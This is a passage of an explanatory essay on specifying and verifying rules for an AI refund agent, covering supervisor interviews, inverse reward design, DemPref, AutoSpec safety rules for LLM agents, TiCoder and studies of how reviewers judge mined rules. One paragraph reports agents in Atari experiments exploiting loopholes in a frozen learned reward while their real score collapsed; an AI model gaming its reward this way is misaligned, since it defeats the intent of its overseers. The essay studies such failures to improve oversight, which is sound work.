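The engineer takes three candidate rules to the supervisor, each with some of the cases behind it.

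She confirms the approval rule. The engineer then shows her the eight large refunds that have no recorded approval. She remembers approving two of them in person and says the other six were mistakes during a busy week. Her answer also shows that the agent needs a written record of each approval, since it can't rely on approvals given in person.

She rejects the weekday rule because the office simply closes at weekends.

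The third candidate is the phone call staff make before sending money to a different card. "Of course we phone them," she says. "Anyone could have sent that email." A clerk might have given the same reason in a narrated recording without being asked.

The engineer can also use the log to check what she says. Suppose she adds that staff never refund the same order twice. The engineer searches the log and finds 11 orders with two refunds, and in each the customer had returned two items on different days. She meant that staff never refund the same *item* twice. An agent that followed the rule as she first stated it would have refused 11 legitimate refunds.

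This conversation improves all three rules and adds a fourth, but it can't reveal a case that isn't in the log and that nobody has thought of. Suppose a video spreads on social media explaining that the agent refunds any "empty parcel" claim under $200, and 400 people try it in one night. If each claims $199, the company loses nearly $80,000 without the agent breaking any confirmed rule. Human staff would have become suspicious after the first few claims, so it never occurred to the supervisor that this needed a rule. Angluin's teacher would have given this case as a counterexample.

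The company can still limit the damage without foreseeing the video. For example, it could cap the total the agent pays in a night, or have the agent stop when one type of claim becomes far more common than in the log.

### A stated reward as evidence

The agent in this example takes its instructions literally in a situation that their author never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat a stated reward as evidence about the reward its designer intended. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

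P(*R*′ | *R*) ∝ exp(β × *R*(behaviour that *R*′ produces in those situations))

*R*′ is the stated reward and *R* the intended one. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible *R*.

In their main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target, but forgets that some places have lava. Because the designer considered only situations without lava, the stated reward fits an intention to avoid lava at all costs and indifference to lava equally well. An agent that plans for the worse possibilities goes around the lava.

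Suppose the refund manager writes "pay valid claims under $200 immediately". This works well if the company gets a few claims for empty parcels each week. But the manager could have written it whether the company wants to pay every such claim, however many arrive, or would want to stop paying and investigate a sudden surge. If claims surged, an agent that considers both possibilities would pause and ask a person.

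This method requires someone to describe the situations the manager had in mind. The log is a good starting point because it contains the cases she has seen. The drawback is that the agent might also stop for something harmless that the log doesn't contain, such as a rush of returns after Christmas when the log didn't include a Christmas.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Researchers in robotics combined data with questions earlier, because people often find robots hard to steer. A demonstration contains a lot of information, but if the person handles the controls badly, some of that information is wrong. A choice between two finished movements is more accurate but reveals little. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use each where it works best. Their method, DemPref, has two stages:

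1. The person demonstrates the task. DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to the goal, and uses the demonstration to estimate which weights are likely.
2. DemPref generates pairs of movements, asks the person which is better, and updates the weights after each answer. In the full version, the person ranks the two new movements together with the best one so far.

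In simulations, a method that used only questions needed 30 of them in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a robot arm to match what DemPref achieved with one demonstration and 10 questions. In the reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which Palan and colleagues blame on the poor quality of the demonstrations. Their formula for the first stage may also contribute, because it leaves out the denominator of the noisy-choice model, a shortcut that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called ad hoc.

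Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a box. They used five demonstrations in one condition, and DemPref, with one demonstration plus 15 questions, in the other. They judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task and preferred to train a robot that way in future. Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations never reached for the goal, because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the box, which in one of the tests stood closer than before. However, participants didn't find DemPref easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

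DemPref picks questions by a rule called volume removal, which favours pairs of movements for which either answer would rule out many possible weights. With the exact noisy-choice formula, this rule gives the highest possible score to a question comparing two identical movements. The person would pick each half the time whatever the weights are, so the question's information gain is zero. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with DemPref, uses information gain instead and also accounts for how hard each question is for the person to answer.

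Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, applied the same idea to nine video games. The agent first learned to imitate an expert player. Annotators then compared clips of its play, each under two seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward from their choices. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In two games with hard-to-find rewards, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons without demonstrations.

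Most of these "annotators" were programs that knew the game's score. Human annotators did about as well in most games but clearly worse in three. Sometimes they tried to encourage promising moves, and the agent got stuck repeating them.

For a company, the most useful experiment is by Ibarz and colleagues, who froze a learned reward that had already produced a good player and trained a new agent on it. In three games, the new agent found loopholes that raised its learned reward while its real score collapsed. When annotators kept comparing clips during training, they could mark down each loophole soon after the agent started using it. A refund company that questions its supervisor only once, before launch, has no such way to correct loopholes its agent finds later.

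Developers of language models have since adopted the same order. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 first on answers people wrote and then on people's rankings of the model's own answers. In their 2022 paper, raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Correcting expert rules with labelled runs

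If a company already has written rules, people's verdicts on finished runs can be used to correct them. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, automated this in June 2026. They start with safety rules that experts wrote for LLM agents. Each rule is a combination of *predicates*, small programs that answer a yes-or-no question about one step, such as whether a command deletes files. The rules flag a run if any rule matches any step. People label each run safe or unsafe without having to say which step was wrong. AutoSpec then repeats five steps:

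1. It replays the labelled runs and collects the counterexamples, meaning unsafe runs that the rules missed and safe runs that they flagged.
2. A logic solver looks for the simplest combination of predicates that separates the missed runs from the wrongly flagged ones.
3. AutoSpec turns these predicates into possible edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule.
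4. It tests the edited rule sets on the labelled runs and selects the one with the highest F1 score. Precision is the first tie-breaker.
5. It keeps this rule set if the score has improved and stops otherwise. It also stops when it reaches a target score or a maximum number of rounds.

In the paper's running example, the first rule flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine scripts that only install software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The rule also misses a script that steals passwords by another route, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for programs that read credentials and contact an outside computer.

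The refund company could use AutoSpec to update its phone-call rule. Once customers can confirm a new card through a secure form, the rule flags harmless cases, clerks label them safe, and AutoSpec adds an exception for the form. But AutoSpec only combines existing predicates, so someone must first write one that detects the form. Its rules also apply to one step at a time, so the approval rule would need a predicate like "a supervisor approved this refund earlier", which already contains most of the rule.

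Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 291 runs. Some came from agents that execute code and the others from simulated household robots.

| | Code execution | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled runs | 191, of which 91 unsafe | 100, of which 52 unsafe |
| Expert rules: precision, recall | 0.54, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.33 |
| Expert rules: F1 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Language model that classifies runs: F1 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
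| AutoSpec: F1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| AutoSpec, separate test on the 30% of tasks held out: F1 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The expert rules failed in opposite ways, with many false alarms about code and many missed dangers in the household. AutoSpec improved both.

The last row is the best guide to how the rules would do on new tasks. The paper says the 0.98 and 0.93 also come from runs that AutoSpec hadn't used, but its counts don't fit this. The household errors fit only a test on all 52 unsafe runs. For code, AutoSpec's figures imply 48 unsafe runs and the expert rules' figures imply 38, so the researchers apparently scored the two on different sets of runs. In the separate test, the household rules missed one unsafe run in nine, and one alarm in five was false. That test had only about 30 household runs, so a few different runs could change these figures considerably.

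The code experiment may also be easier than real use. A language model generated the safe runs from prompts for harmless operations that resembled the dangerous ones but did not trigger the security predicates.

In practice, Ma and colleagues expect the labels to come from people who approve or reject an agent's actions during their work. This worries me more than the small test sets, because if the refund supervisor approves requests without reading them, AutoSpec will treat each approval as proof that the rules are too strict and loosen them.

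Ten practitioners compared AutoSpec's rules with the language model's explanations. They preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons and rated the other 19 as ties. But they had seen the correct label for each run, so we don't know whether they would have noticed a bad rule.

### Confirming intent through tests

People may find it easier to judge what a rule does in one case than to judge the rule itself. TiCoder, a tool for programmers, relies on this. The programmer describes a function in words, and a language model writes several versions of it along with some tests. TiCoder then shows the programmer a test on which the versions disagree, and the programmer says whether the test's result is what they want. TiCoder discards the versions that don't match the answer and repeats this step if necessary.

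Suppose the refund manager says that customers can return items "within 30 days". A language model writes ten versions of this rule in code. Six count from the order date and four from the delivery date. A good test is to ask her whether a customer can return an item on 2 April if they ordered it on 1 March and received it on 5 March. That is 32 days after the order and 28 after the delivery, so her answer eliminates either six versions or four. If all ten are equally likely, her answer provides 0.97 bits of information on average. The manager may never have noticed that her rule was ambiguous, and she can clarify it without reading any code.

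*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik et al., 2024) tested TiCoder with fifteen programmers, who judged generated code more accurately with the tool and found the work less demanding. In a larger experiment with simulated users, the models' first choice solved an average of 46 percentage points more of the problems after up to five answers. The simulated users always knew the right answer, but a real manager might still be deciding what she wants, like the people whose criteria changed as they graded.

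### When reviewers get it wrong

Sending mined rules to a person helps only if that person can tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Staats, Hong and colleagues tested this in *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), using two experiments with 30 students. Each student received a small Java program and about 100 invariants that Daikon had inferred from running it, and had to mark each one as correct or incorrect.

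On average, students rejected between 9% and 32% of the correct invariants and accepted between 26% and 59% of the incorrect ones, depending on the program and the group. One program in the second experiment had 85 invariants, of which 55 were correct. At the average error rates for that program, a reviewer would keep about 41 correct invariants and 18 incorrect ones. The share of correct invariants would rise from 65% to only 70%, and the reviewer would discard about a quarter of the correct ones.

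Students' grades and programming experience didn't explain who did well, and program size and invariant complexity didn't explain much either. But the researchers noticed a pattern in the incorrect invariants that nearly everyone accepted. One was that reading the top of a stack returns "null", the value for "nothing there", exactly when the stack is empty. This is plausible but wrong, because a program can also put a null on the stack. That hadn't happened in the runs Daikon observed, and the students didn't think of it. The refund company would miss the 400 empty parcels in the same way.

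Schiller, Donohue and colleagues point out in *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* (2014) that Staats and colleagues had hidden the conditions that must hold before each procedure runs, which made the task harder. The students also had limited time and were working on paper with unfamiliar code. A supervisor reviewing rules about her own job should do better, but she has to decide what the company wants, whereas the students had to decide only what a program does.

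Schiller and colleagues had two professional developers review inferred contracts for their own software for about an hour each. The first accepted 13 and marked 28 as false. The second accepted 35 and marked none as false. One of those 35 wrongly required a piece of text always to have the same value, presumably because it had never varied in the recorded runs. The second developer knew the code but still made the same mistake as accepting the weekday rule.

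The developers mostly accepted the kind of rule they already wrote. Of the 48 contracts they inserted, 36 only checked that a value wasn't missing. Showing people mined rules can remind them of things they know, as it did with the phone calls, but it may do less to broaden their idea of what a rule could be. The first developer also wanted to see the recorded values behind each suggestion. This would be easy at the refund desk, where the engineer can attach the cases.

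Using more reviewers helps, but only with careful supervision. *Mining Specifications from Documentation Using a Crowd* (Sun, Brown and colleagues, 2019) describes *CrowdSpec*, in which 198 paid online workers checked 1,998 possible rules about the order of calls in three Java libraries. The workers saw the documentation and an automatic miner's verdict, and said whether they agreed. Three to five workers judged each rule, and the majority decided.

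| Library | True rules | Recall, miner alone | Recall, miner and crowd | Precision, miner alone | Precision, miner and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HashSet, first group | 56 of 1,014 | 46% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| HashSet, second group | 56 of 1,014 | 46% | 73% | 100% | 89% |
| StringTokenizer | 35 of 384 | 40% | 54% | 52% | 68% |
| StackAr | 43 of 600 | 79% | 93% | 100% | 87% |

The crowd found many rules that the miner had missed, because the documentation covered behaviour that the recorded runs did not. Sun and colleagues also report accuracies of 93% to 98.5%, but so few of the rules were true that answering "false" every time would score 91% to 94%.

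In an earlier attempt, the workers had to pass a qualification test, but there were no checks on their answers afterwards. Accuracy was between 42% and 52%, and fewer than one in seven of the rules they called true were actually true. The later version rejected contradictory answers, warned people who rushed, and gave questions with known answers to those who kept rushing. Even then, in 18% of the mistakes the researchers analysed, the worker gave a correct explanation but pressed the wrong button. A company could catch slips like these by asking reviewers for a one-line reason and comparing it with their verdict.

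Three of the researchers also judged every rule separately and then discussed the ones they disagreed about. The study can't measure how accurate their conclusions were, because these were used as the correct answers for judging everyone else. But most of the disagreements were oversights or misunderstandings about what counted as a true rule, which are easy to clear up by talking. At the refund desk, the supervisor, a clerk and someone from finance could each review the mined rules alone, then meet to discuss the ones they disagree about. This would not catch a false rule that all three accept.
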